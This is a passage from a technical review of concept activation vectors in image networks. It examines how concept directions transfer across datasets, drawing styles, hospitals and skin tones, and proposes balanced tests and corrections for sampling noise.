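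The best text embedding for a task may not correspond to any sensible phrase. Kamiya and colleagues studied *prompt learning*, which improves CLIP's classification by directly adjusting the numbers that represent a prompt. Before and after this training, they described each class's text embedding as a combination of dictionary words. On average, only 1.6 of the ten most important words stayed in the top ten. For the satellite-image class "Annual Crop Land", words such as "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops".

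Some of this turnover comes from the method, which can swap one related word for another without changing the embedding much. But an embedding trained to separate classes, like a classifier CAV, may also include components unrelated to the word's meaning.

Moayeri and colleagues observed that CLIP's text encoder often fails to account for negation. So to find pictures of skis without snow or people, they encoded "skis", "snow" and "human" separately, then kept images that scored high for "skis" and low for the other two.

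This casts doubt on one use of language-guided CAVs. To correct a classifier that confuses two classes, Huang and colleagues describe the first class with the prompt "a photo of class k, not k'", where k' is the second class. An encoder that ignores "not" would treat this as a mention of both classes. The correction raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 70.3%, but this gain doesn't show that the direction pointed away from the second class. Subtracting the embedding of the second class's name from that of the first would express the contrast without relying on the word "not".

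Writing a prompt in another language could shift a direction in two ways. One shift would be the same for all prompts in that language. Such a shift can have visual side effects, at least in an image generator, where Zeng and colleagues' direction from English to French made people look more feminine. Centring French prompts on the average of French texts should remove this shift. The other shift would be specific to each word, because translations often differ slightly in meaning, and centring would not remove it. The experiments on Text-to-Concept, TextCAVs and language-guided CAVs used English prompts, so they don't measure how large either shift is for a CAV.

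## Agreement between directions learned from different image datasets

Redrawing the negative examples from the same collection usually changes a CAV only moderately, but taking both the positive and negative examples from another dataset can give a nearly perpendicular CAV for the same concept in the same network. Two very different vectors can detect a concept equally well, so this disagreement doesn't prove that either CAV is wrong.

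### Thirty-two concepts in two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to study how the probe dataset affects concept explanations. They examined a ResNet18 trained on Places365 to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They took their probe images from two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

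The comparison covered 32 concepts that appear in at least 1% of the images. Each CAV came from a logistic regression classifier trained on the network's penultimate layer for one concept and one dataset, with 60% of the images used for training, 20% for choosing the regularization penalty and 20% for testing. The classifiers did well on new images from their own dataset, but the two CAVs for a concept bore little resemblance to each other.

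| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Person | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
| Pot | 0.793 | 0.852 | 0.142 |
| Chair | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 0.959 | 0.912 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

The paper gives the average similarity as 0.078 in its text and 0.087 in its table. The supplement lists all 32 values, which have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the text probably reports the median. A cosine similarity of 0.0875 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees.

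Classifier accuracy doesn't predict how well the CAVs agree. The network's activations separate sofas much better than pots in both datasets, yet the CAVs for "pot" are more alike across the datasets than those for "sofa".

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the CAVs differ because the datasets do. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. This example is weak evidence, because "dog" is not among the 32 concepts. "Chair" is one of them, and its two CAVs are almost perpendicular even though chairs are about as common in ADE20k (16.7% of images) as in Pascal (13.5%). Frequency alone would not change the direction of a mean-difference CAV, because an average doesn't depend on how many images go into it.

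The concept's surroundings are a more likely cause. The supplement shows that Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to feature a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. People also appear in Pascal's tree farm pictures but not in ADE20k's.

The researchers found the same problem when they labelled 123 individual neurons with the concept that best matched each one's activity. The labels from the two datasets were very different for 60 neurons according to the main text, or 69 according to the supplement. For example, one neuron was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

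### How to read a low cosine similarity

The penultimate layer of a ResNet18 has 512 dimensions. The cosine similarity between two random directions in that space averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. Of the 32 similarities, 29 are positive and 14 are more than two standard deviations above zero. Random directions would produce fewer than one that high on average, so the agreement is probably real, though weak.

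The baseline of 0.044 may be too low, because classifier CAVs are not random directions. They tend to lie along directions in which the activations vary little, which leaves fewer dimensions for them to differ in and makes large similarities more likely by chance. Shuffling the concept labels in both datasets, retraining the classifiers and comparing the resulting vectors could give a better baseline.

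The upper end of the scale needs a baseline too. Even two halves of one dataset give different CAVs. Let $r_A$ be the cosine similarity between CAVs from two halves of dataset A, $r_B$ the same for dataset B, and $r_{AB}$ the similarity between a CAV from half of A and a CAV from half of B. If sampling noise is independent, the similarity between the underlying directions is roughly

$$\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_A \, r_B}}$$

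Suppose $r_{AB}$ is 0.09. If the directions learned from the two halves of each dataset have a similarity of 0.9, the corrected similarity between datasets is 0.10, and the datasets really give different directions. If the halves give a similarity of only 0.2, the corrected similarity is 0.45, and much of the apparent disagreement is noise.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report how well directions learned from two halves of ADE20k, or two halves of Pascal, agree. For common concepts, thousands of training images should keep the noise small. But a concept present in only 1% of images has about 118 positive training examples in ADE20k and 61 in Pascal.

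The datasets should also supply the same number of examples, since two classifier CAVs can differ simply because one dataset is larger. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images to score highly along CAVs trained on 10 to 1,000 examples. With more examples, classifier CAVs for "dog" represented more distinctive features, such as eyes and snouts, while mean-difference CAVs hardly changed.

A CAV can still work on the other dataset when the similarity between the two datasets' CAVs is low, even after correction. Suppose stripes raise the activation of two neurons by 2 each, and each neuron otherwise varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each separates striped from unstriped images with an AUC of 0.92. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, many different vectors can separate a few hundred images, and small differences between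 datasets can determine which one a classifier finds.

A high cosine similarity between two directions doesn't guarantee that both will detect the concept well in a new dataset either. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only the first responds to stripes. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.25) have a cosine similarity of 0.97. If the second neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 10 in a new dataset, (1, 0) still separates striped images from the rest with an AUC of 0.92, but the AUC for (1, 0.25) drops to 0.70.

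A low similarity is more worrying for TCAV scores than for detection. If the angle between two CAVs is θ degrees and the gradient of the class score points in a random direction, the probability that both sensitivities have the same sign is

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{180}$$

For a random gradient, two CAVs 85 degrees apart would give the same sign 53% of the time, barely above chance. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, they would agree 86% of the time. Real gradients are not random, and they may lie mainly along whatever the two CAVs share, so the true agreement could be much higher. This would be easy to check at the scene network's penultimate layer, where each class has a single gradient, by counting how many of the 365 classes get the same sign from both CAVs. Ramaswamy and colleagues compare the vectors but not these signs.

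### Using a direction on another dataset

A more direct test of agreement is to use the CAV from one dataset on the other. A user can check whether it still separates images with and without the concept, whether it gives the same sensitivities, and whether moving activations along it has the expected effect, and these three results can differ.

Tětková and colleagues tested detection with five concepts: bicycle, bottle, cat, potted plant and sheep. They trained linear classifiers on images from Wikimedia Commons and applied them to 200 positive and 200 negative images per concept from Pascal VOC, a labelled collection of photographs. To compare the directions learned from the two datasets, they also trained CAVs on Pascal VOC. The results below are for the image model data2vec, before and after further training on the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

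| Network | Accuracy on Pascal VOC | Cosine similarity between Wikimedia and Pascal CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 65–85% | 0.15–0.35 |
| Further trained on ImageNet classes | 73–97% (later layers) | 0.2–0.5 |

On new Wikimedia images, the classifiers were 80–90% accurate. In the later layers of the second network, they therefore kept most of their ability to detect these concepts when the dataset changed, although the CAVs from the two datasets were at least 60 degrees apart. This is good evidence that a CAV can generalise even when its cosine similarity to a CAV from another dataset is low. However, the evidence is limited to five everyday objects and doesn't extend to TCAV scores.

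Tětková and colleagues compare the similarities between datasets with the 0.7 to 0.85 they found when they redrew only the negatives. That comparison makes the datasets look more different than they may be, because changing the dataset changes the positives too. For mean-difference CAVs whose two sets contribute equal noise, a similarity of 0.75 with new negatives would fall to 0.5 with new positives as well. Against a ceiling of 0.5, a similarity of 0.35 between datasets is fairly high. (Their CAVs came from classifiers, so this is only a rough guide.)

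Accuracy can also understate how well a direction transfers, because it depends on the classifier's offset. A general difference in lighting or framing can shift every score in the new dataset to one side of the boundary. Such shifts don't change AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

A test with two drawing styles shows how much this calibration can matter. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, for *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* Every scene contains four people and two animals, whose positions follow the same set of coordinates in both styles. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the 12 position coordinates from the activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. They then used each probe on the other style, after subtracting each style's average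 activation.

| Network | Correlation with true position, same style | Correlation, other style |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Same architecture, untrained | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The directions partly transferred, but the predictions had the wrong scale, so Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the predictions using half the images in the new style. DINOv3's predictions then explained 16% of the variation in position for transfer one way and 31% for transfer the other way, compared with 1% and 2% for the untrained network.

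With a better-chosen penalty, a linear probe on an untrained network explained 66% of the variation in position within one style. Kutluozen and colleagues note that a large enough set of random features lets a linear probe read out almost any smoothly varying property of an image. Good detection within one dataset is therefore weak evidence that training gave the network a direction for the concept. Transfer to another style is stronger evidence, although the researchers stress that passing their tests doesn't prove that the concept dominates the representation.

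A separate test is to move a model's activations along directions learned from another dataset. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) took directions for left, middle and right from the What'sUp dataset and used them to try to correct mistakes that the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B made about left and right in COCO photographs. Moving the activations along these directions corrected 46.9% of the held-out mistakes, compared with 6.2% for random directions.

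The same paper found that a direction can detect a concept poorly in new images and still improve the model's output when amplified. A probe trained on left and right classified above and below with only 60% accuracy, but amplifying its direction corrected a third of the model's mistakes about above and below. The paper suggests that both pairs share a component for "first" and "second", so the direction may represent something broader than left and right.

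The evidence on corrupted or unusual images is less direct. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' augmentation robustness measures how much scores change when an image loses its colour or gains noise, but not whether the scores still separate the two sets. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a language model to judge whether the concepts active in a vision transformer matched the picture. The concepts matched less often for images with unfamiliar content or an altered appearance than for ordinary ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. These concepts came from sparse autoencoders, so CAVs may behave differently. In Tětková and colleagues' experiment, transfer worked best in the later layers.

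### Which concepts carry over

The broadest recent evidence comes from Sonthalia and colleagues' study of 46 vision models. It compares changes such as "two to three" across deliberately different kinds of image, so it is not a replication of Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment. For every concept, at least 97.8% of the tests within one kind of image found a consistent direction, but the results between kinds varied greatly.

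| Change of concept | Kinds of image | Tests passed between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | Photographs, sketches and other styles | 99.3% |
| Young to old | Faces and hands | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | Various subjects | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | Various subjects | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | Various subjects | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | Various subjects | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | Carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms | 51.8% |
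| Two to three | Digits, fingers, dots and spheres | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | Various subjects | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | Various subjects | 18.3% |

Concepts with many kinds of image count more toward the overall pass rate of 52.2%. If every concept counts equally, the average pass rate is 67%.

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a direction carries over when the visible sign of the concept stays the same. A horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and age wrinkles both faces and hands. A handwritten 3 and three raised fingers share no such feature. This could also explain the low figure for "dry to wet", since water looks different on different surfaces. The explanation fits "ancient to modern" less well, because that direction carried over well even though old things of different kinds can look very different.

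The pass rates measure whether agreement is detectable, not how strong it is. In a supervised vision transformer, some pairs passed with an average cosine similarity of only 0.03. Weak agreement was harder to detect for the seven attributes from foggy to wet because they had only 30 images per value and kind, compared with about 151 for "dog to horse". But the number of images can't explain why "foggy to sunny" passed so much more often than "dry to wet".

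Agreement also depends heavily on the network. Sonthalia and colleagues learned a direction for the change from two to three using pictures of dots, then tested it on spheres. In the supervised transformer, the average cosine similarity was 0.05, compared with a ceiling of 0.46 for the direction learned from spheres. In SigLIP, which trains on images and text, the figures were 0.54 and 0.77. For this change, all 12 comparisons between kinds passed in a CLIP model, but only four passed in the supervised transformer.

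Captions may help because the word "three" can accompany images of both fingers and digits. The models differ in other ways, such as their training images, and the researchers don't claim to have found the cause. The ResNet18 in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment was supervised, so the CAVs of newer vision-language models might agree better across ADE20k and Pascal.

Sonthalia and colleagues also used directions learned from one kind of image to classify another, after estimating the new midpoint from five labelled images per value. Across the 46 models, accuracy tended to be higher when cosine similarity was higher. The rank correlations (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) were 0.77 for numbers, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for sunniness. Cosine similarity is therefore useful for comparing models in the same way on the same images, but there is no fixed value below which transfer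 fails.

Astolfi and colleagues compared CAVs learned from real and generated images and found that agreement varied similarly between concepts. Cosine similarities were 0.71 to 0.87, depending on the generator, for "honeycombed" and "steeple", which have a distinctive form, and 0.25 to 0.50 for "plastic" and "glass", which can take almost any shape.

A stable visible sign could plausibly explain the results for these concepts too, but the concepts were not chosen to test that explanation, and it doesn't account for every result. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' data, the CAVs for "ceiling" agreed relatively well across datasets, as did those for "floor", but those for "wall" had a cosine similarity of 0.027. A proper test would measure how much each concept's appearance varies between datasets, then check whether that variation predicts how well its CAV transfers.

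### Matching the examples to the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and they propose a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the scene network's final layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is the closer match to Places365. For a bird classifier whose probe images came from the same collection as its training images, the figure was 89.3%.

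These figures rank the datasets, but they don't show that a closer match gives better CAVs. To show that, the researchers would have had to compare the CAVs with a known direction, or at least with CAVs built from Places365 images.

An earlier experiment by Rane and colleagues supports the advice to use probe images that resemble the training data, because a microscope lens seemed important only when the probe images were unlike those the network had trained on. Nicolson and colleagues' experiment with red triangles is a reason for caution, because a probe dataset that copies the training data also copies its associations.

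Nicolson and colleagues instead recommend designing the probe dataset to match the concept that the CAV should represent. The two recommendations are compatible if they apply to different choices. The pictures should be a type the network can process normally, such as ordinary photographs for a network trained on photographs. Within that type, the user should choose examples that break the usual associations, such as horses on beaches and in stables as well as in pastures, with other animals in the same places as negatives.

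Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concept explanations apply only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. This is too strong for concept detection, because the classifiers from Wikimedia worked well on Pascal VOC in later layers. But it is a sensible default for TCAV scores, since two CAVs that both detect a concept can still give opposite results for whether it raises or lowers a class score. A user with a second labelled dataset can check for this by building another CAV from it and comparing the signs of the sensitivities for the same class images.

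## Transfer across patient groups, hospitals and countries

Two hospitals can differ in their patients, their equipment and the people who label their images, so a CAV learned at one may not hold at the other. A CAV may also fail to transfer between images of light and dark skin, or between images of kitchens in two countries. Few studies test this transfer directly. Most examine the concept labels, how strongly a network encodes the hospital, or the accuracy of a final classifier. A classifier's poor accuracy in a new group is not evidence against a CAV, because the errors may be unrelated to the concept.

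### Why a direction fails in a new group

Suppose a user computes a CAV from group A and applies it to group B. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the mean-difference CAVs of the two groups at their original lengths. A proof in *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) implies that the distance between B's positive and negative averages along A's CAV, scaled to length 1, is

$$\lVert u_B \rVert \cos(u_A, u_B)$$

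For example, if the scores are normally distributed and $u_B$ is three times as long as their standard deviation, A's CAV detects the concept in B with an AUC of 0.98 at a cosine similarity of 1, 0.86 at 0.5, and 0.5 at 0. If the similarity is negative, the CAV tends to rank B's images without the concept above those with it.

The two directions can differ because the concept looks different in the new group. For example, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* that the pigment in dark skin often masks erythema, the redness of inflamed skin, and the inflamed area may look violet or dusky instead. A CAV that represents "redder than the surrounding skin" will miss many of these cases.

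The directions can also differ because the confounds differ, even when the concept looks the same. The Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes an example found with MONET, a model that connects pictures of skin disease with medical terms. In the ISIC skin-lesion collection, redness is associated with malignant lesions in images from a Barcelona hospital but with benign ones in images from Vienna. A CAV for "malignant" learned from the Barcelona images may therefore include redness, which would lower its scores for malignant lesions in the Vienna images.

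A CAV can also fail if the network encodes the group itself along the concept's direction. For instance, a network might use the same neurons for dark patches (hyperpigmentation) and for dark skin in general. Suppose images of light skin score 0 on average without dark patches and 3 with them, the standard deviation is 1, and dark skin adds 2 to every score. The AUC within each group is still 0.98, but with a threshold of 1.5 for everyone, the false alarm rate is 7% on light skin and 69% on dark skin. A step along this CAV also moves the activation towards dark skin, so the TCAV score for hyperpigmentation partly measures sensitivity to skin tone.

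### A high AUC that hides a failure

A concept vector can fail completely on a minority group even when its result for all images together looks good. Suppose 90% of the images with redness (positives) and 90% of those without it (negatives) show light skin. Redness raises the score by three standard deviations on light skin but not at all on dark skin, and the negatives average 0 in both groups. AUC compares every positive with every negative, so there are four kinds of pair, depending on the skin tone in each image.

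| Image with redness | Image without redness | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | Light skin | 81% | 0.983 |
| Light skin | Dark skin | 9% | 0.983 |
| Dark skin | Light skin | 9% | 0.5 |
| Dark skin | Dark skin | 1% | 0.5 |

The pooled AUC is 0.9 × 0.983 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.93, although the CAV does no better than chance on dark skin. Only 1% of the pairs compare two images of dark skin.

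A CAV can perform no better than chance within every group and still get a high pooled AUC. Suppose hospital A supplies 90% of the tumour images and 10% of the normal ones, hospital B supplies the rest, and the CAV gives every image from A the same score and every image from B the same lower score. In 81% of tumour-normal pairs, the tumour image comes from A and the normal image from B, so the CAV ranks them correctly. In 18%, both images come from the same hospital and tie, and in 1% the order is wrong. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the AUC within each hospital is 0.5.

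### Skin tone

Li and colleagues audited SkinCon, in which dermatologists labeled 3,230 images from the Fitzpatrick17k collection for 48 concepts. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,176 images of light skin and 242 of dark skin. They compared only images of the same disease, so a different mix of diseases in each group could not explain the results.

The odds that an image had the label "erythema" were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. For hyperpigmentation the ratio was 6.2, and for hypopigmentation (pale patches) it was 4.5. Papules and scale, two concepts that don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

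Some of this may reflect real differences between patients, especially in pigment changes, which are more common after inflammation in darker skin. For erythema, the more likely cause is that annotators could not see it. Li and colleagues tried to confirm this with captions that other dermatologists had checked, but they had only 109 suitable images and the result was inconclusive.

They then trained a concept bottleneck model on the labels, without skin type data. On new images, its odds ratio for erythema was 0.25, so it had learned most of the pattern. The whole network of a concept bottleneck model learns from the labels, so this result doesn't measure a CAV. But a user who builds an erythema CAV from SkinCon starts from the same labels.

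As a rough calculation, if annotators mark erythema on 40% of the light-skin images, an odds ratio of 0.17 implies they mark it on about 10% of the dark-skin ones. If we exclude intermediate skin tones, a randomly drawn positive set would then be 5% dark skin and a negative set 24%. Light skin would be a confound, so a step towards "erythema" would also be a step towards lighter skin.

Software for finding label errors is unlikely to catch the problem. Li and colleagues tested whether three detectors could identify, among images without the erythema label, those whose captions mentioned erythema. The detectors' AUCs were 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65, while a baseline that used only the disease reached 0.72. The detectors rely on a model trained on the same labels, so the model may have learned to reproduce the omissions.

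Faulty labels also complicate tests of image-text models. MONET's concept scores agreed with the SkinCon labels about equally well for light, intermediate and dark skin. This is encouraging, but the result is averaged over 21 concepts and could hide a failure on erythema. Where the labels omit faint erythema, a model that also misses it is scored as correct.

CAV sensitivities have done well in a controlled test of shifting confounds. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* tested them on models trained on synthetic pictures in which one feature, such as a colour, had a strong negative correlation with the label (−0.8). The correlation was positive in the images used to compute the CAVs. The sensitivities still had the right sign for the feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method that uses only correlations between concepts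 and outputs.

The result therefore need not reverse at a hospital where the correlation between a sign and a diagnosis is different. However, the experiment used each CAV on the same kind of images it was computed from, so it did not test a CAV from one group on another. It also left out positional features, such as left and right, because the method had already failed on them.

### Hospitals, stains and scanners

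Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue and examine them under a microscope, increasingly as digital scans. Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan the tissue, and networks detect these differences. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen studied ten foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tissue images. They trained linear classifiers on each model's activations for 2,000 small patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For Phikon-v2, the classifiers identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

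In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) evaluated 20 models on PathoROB, a larger benchmark with images from 34 centres, and found weaknesses of this kind in all of them. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, reports 88% to 98% accuracy in identifying the hospital.

These results show that the networks encode which hospital an image came from, but not whether they encode it along the direction for "tumour". Two properties can both be easy to read from the same activations and still have perpendicular directions. Comparing the tumour scores of normal tissue from different hospitals could test this.

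A third study comes closer to testing CAVs. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to separate tumour from normal tissue in CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals. Each classifier's weights are a classifier CAV for "tumour". Every training set had 15,000 tumour patches and 15,000 normal ones, and only the mixture of hospitals changed.

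| Share of tumour patches from hospital 1 | Share of normal patches from hospital 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 33% |
| 83% | 17% |
| 100% | 0% |

The test set had the opposite association, with all its tumour patches from hospital 2 and all its normal patches from hospital 1. Accuracy was above 90% with the evenly mixed training set. It dropped considerably with the 83% set, and with the 100% set it fell below the 50% expected from guessing, because the classifiers had learned to recognise the hospital.

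The evenly mixed set shows that a network can encode the hospital very strongly and still have a direction for "tumour" that works at both hospitals. The choice of examples determined whether the classifier found that direction. Each hospital has to supply the same share of the positives as of the negatives. Equal totals are not enough, because the failed set also contained equal numbers of images from each hospital.

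Ordinary collections can contain a milder version of this confound. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) reports that in Camelyon17, which covers more hospitals, stain colour alone partly separates tumour from normal tissue in the training images, even though each hospital contributes equal numbers of both. The hospitals also see different proportions of early and late cancers, so their tumours look different.

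Stain normalisation, which adjusts every image to a common colour scheme, removes only part of the information that identifies the hospital. In CAMELYON16, linear classifiers still identified the hospital with over 97% accuracy for most models after normalisation. Normalisation improved tumour detection when the training sets were unbalanced, but accuracy with the completely confounded set stayed below chance.

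*Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019), an early application of concept vectors to Camelyon17, also used stain normalisation. It computes directions for measured quantities, such as contrast, instead of yes-or-no concepts. Its direction for the Euler number, a measure of shape, was so unstable that it may have been random, yet the TCAV significance test did not reject it. Users should therefore check that a direction is stable within one hospital before testing whether it holds at another.

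### Chest X-rays and retinas

In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), Maksudov, Curran and Mileo compared CAVs from two hospital collections. They used an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. For atelectasis (a collapsed lung), they trained linear classifiers on batches of 250 positive and 250 negative X-rays from either the NIH collection or CheXpert.

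| CAVs compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two from NIH | 0.27 |
| Two from CheXpert | 0.22 |
| One from each | 0.10 |
| Average of several NIH CAVs and average of several CheXpert CAVs | 0.41 |
| A CAV and a random vector | 0.00 |

Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the CAVs generalise across datasets. The similarity is only 0.10, but even CAVs from the same collection agree poorly. Correcting for sampling noise, as described in the previous section, raises the similarity to 0.10/√(0.27 × 0.22), or about 0.42, close to the figure for the averaged CAVs.

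The true agreement between the two collections may be higher. Similarities within each collection have a standard deviation of about 0.25, compared with 0.08 between collections, which suggests that the within-collection figures include each CAV's similarity of 1 with itself. Ten CAVs per collection would fit the reported numbers. Without the self-comparisons, the average similarities within the collections would be about 0.18 and 0.13, and the corrected similarity between collections would be 0.65. Either way, the two collections give related but clearly different directions for atelectasis.

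Differences in labelling may explain some of the gap, because each collection used its own software to extract labels from radiologists' reports. The researchers also used the CAVs to alter X-rays and measured how well the changes overlapped with the area marked for the condition, with 1 being a perfect match. For an enlarged heart, the overlap was 0.36 with the averaged NIH CAV and 0.22 with the averaged CheXpert CAV. For fluid around the lungs, both were about 0.05. None of these measurements shows how well a CAV from one collection detects the condition in the other. There are also no TCAV scores, because an autoencoder has no classes.

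*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) uses CAVs built from retinal images pooled from four datasets. It draws 45 positive and 45 negative images per concept at random and computes TCAV scores with 20 different negative sets. Pooling makes the examples more varied, but it can't show whether the concept direction holds in each dataset. An even split would leave only about 11 positive images per dataset, too few to compute separate CAVs reliably. Random drawing also doesn't ensure that each dataset supplies the same share of the positive images as of the negative images.

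### Faces and household objects

The same three failures could affect CAVs for faces, though a CAV for "smiling" built from CelebA's celebrity faces might transfer well because a smile involves much the same mouth movement in everyone. Sonthalia and colleagues' direction from young to old usually carried over between faces and hands. This is encouraging for age CAVs, but it does not show that they transfer between demographic groups.

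Confounds are a greater concern. If the young faces in a collection are mostly women and the old ones mostly men, a CAV for "young" will partly represent femininity and could rank a young man below an older woman. A CAV for gender may depend on long hair or make-up, which vary between countries and generations. To expose these problems, a test set needs equal numbers of every combination, such as young men, old men, young women and old women, and the AUC for age needs to be calculated separately for each gender.

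Dollar Street and GeoDE, two collections of everyday objects photographed in different parts of the world, would suit a similar test. A stove may be a gas range in one home and a charcoal burner in another, so the concept looks different. Soap may lie beside a sink or a bucket, so the confounding object differs too. If a network represents dim light and dirt along similar directions, photographs from poorly lit homes will score higher on a CAV for "dirty".

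A user could compute the CAV for "stove" from one region's photographs and measure its AUC on another's. Comparing homes with similar incomes would help separate the effect of country from that of wealth. An object classifier's accuracy in each country would not show whether the CAV transfers, because a network can have a direction that detects stoves well and still assign the picture to the wrong class.

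### A direct test between groups

A proper test would compute the CAV separately in each group and apply it to both:

1. Collect the same number of positive and negative images in each group, with the same labelling rules.
2. Set aside test images and divide the rest of each group into two halves. Keep all images of one patient together, so that a CAV can't succeed by recognising the patient.
3. Compute a CAV from each half, to provide the same split-half baseline as for two datasets.
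4. Measure the AUC of every CAV on the test images of both groups, and compare the average scores of the groups.
5. Compute each CAV's sensitivities for the same class images, and count how often their signs agree.

The pattern of results would point to the cause.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A's CAV and B's CAV both work in both groups | Detection transfers, even if the cosine similarity is low |
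| A's CAV fails in B, but B's own CAV works there | The concept looks different in B, or the confounds differ |
| Neither CAV works in B | The network has no usable direction for the concept in B, or B's labels are poor |
| A's CAV has a good AUC in B, but B's scores are all higher or lower | The network encodes the group along the concept's direction |

A CAV built from group A's examples may fail in group B because the concept looks different there or because the confounds differ. To tell which, the user can match the suspected confounds across the groups and repeat the test. If A's CAV then works in B, the difference in confounds caused the failure.

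Cosine similarity alone would be a poor substitute for the AUCs, as the comparisons between datasets showed. A better measure is the correlation between the scores that the two CAVs give to B's images:

$$\frac{v_A^\top \Sigma_B v_B}{\sqrt{v_A^\top \Sigma_B v_A}\,\sqrt{v_B^\top \Sigma_B v_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance matrix of B's activations, so directions along which those activations hardly vary contribute little to the measure. In a language model, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well directions for truthfulness worked on new kinds of text, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula applies equally to images, though this result comes from text.

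### Matching, balancing and separating the groups

The mean-difference CAV shows what each remedy can achieve. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the average activations of the negative images in each group, and let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be group B's share of the positive and the negative set. Then

$$v = (1-p_+)\,u_A + p_+\,u_B + (p_+ - p_-)(m_B - m_A)$$

The last term adds the difference between the groups to the CAV. Group-matched negatives remove this term by making $p_-$ equal to $p_+$. For example, if 5% of the positives show dark skin, 5% of the negatives should too. Matching takes little effort because negatives are usually plentiful, and the evenly mixed CAMELYON16 set is good evidence that it works. However, that experiment involved one concept and two hospitals, both of which supplied training images, so it doesn't show that the CAV would work at a third hospital.

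Matching does not change the first two terms, so a small group still has little influence on the CAV. Suppose the concept looks so different in the two groups that $u_A$ and $u_B$ are perpendicular, and each is three standard deviations long. If B supplies 10% of both sets, the AUC is 0.98 in A and only 0.59 in B, but if B supplies half, the AUC is 0.93 in both groups. Balancing the groups therefore raises the minority's AUC by much more than it lowers the majority's.

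Balancing the skin tones leaves fewer usable images. In the calculation for SkinCon, about 470 images of light skin and 25 of dark skin had the erythema label. A balanced positive set would contain 50 images, leaving 445 unused. Averaging one mean-difference CAV from each group gives the same balance and uses every image, but the noise from the 25 dark-skin images remains. Neither method corrects the labels. If annotators mark erythema on dark skin only when it is severe, the CAV will represent severe erythema for that group. Li and colleagues recommend that labelling guidelines describe how colour signs look on dark skin.

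Building a separate CAV for each group allows for differences in appearance but needs the most data. Diverse Dermatology Images, another collection with SkinCon labels, has 208 images of light skin, 241 of intermediate skin and 207 of dark skin, according to *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023). A concept present in 10% of the images in each group would have about 66 positive images in total but only about 21 on dark skin. Under the assumptions used earlier for repeated draws, and with as many negatives as positives, two CAVs built from fresh samples would have a cosine similarity of 0.77 with 66 positives and 0.51 with 21.

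There would also be too few images for a precise test. With 21 positives and 186 negatives, an AUC of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, even if no images are set aside to compute the CAV. Separate CAVs make TCAV scores harder to compare, because a difference between the groups may come from the CAVs rather than from how the network treats the patients.

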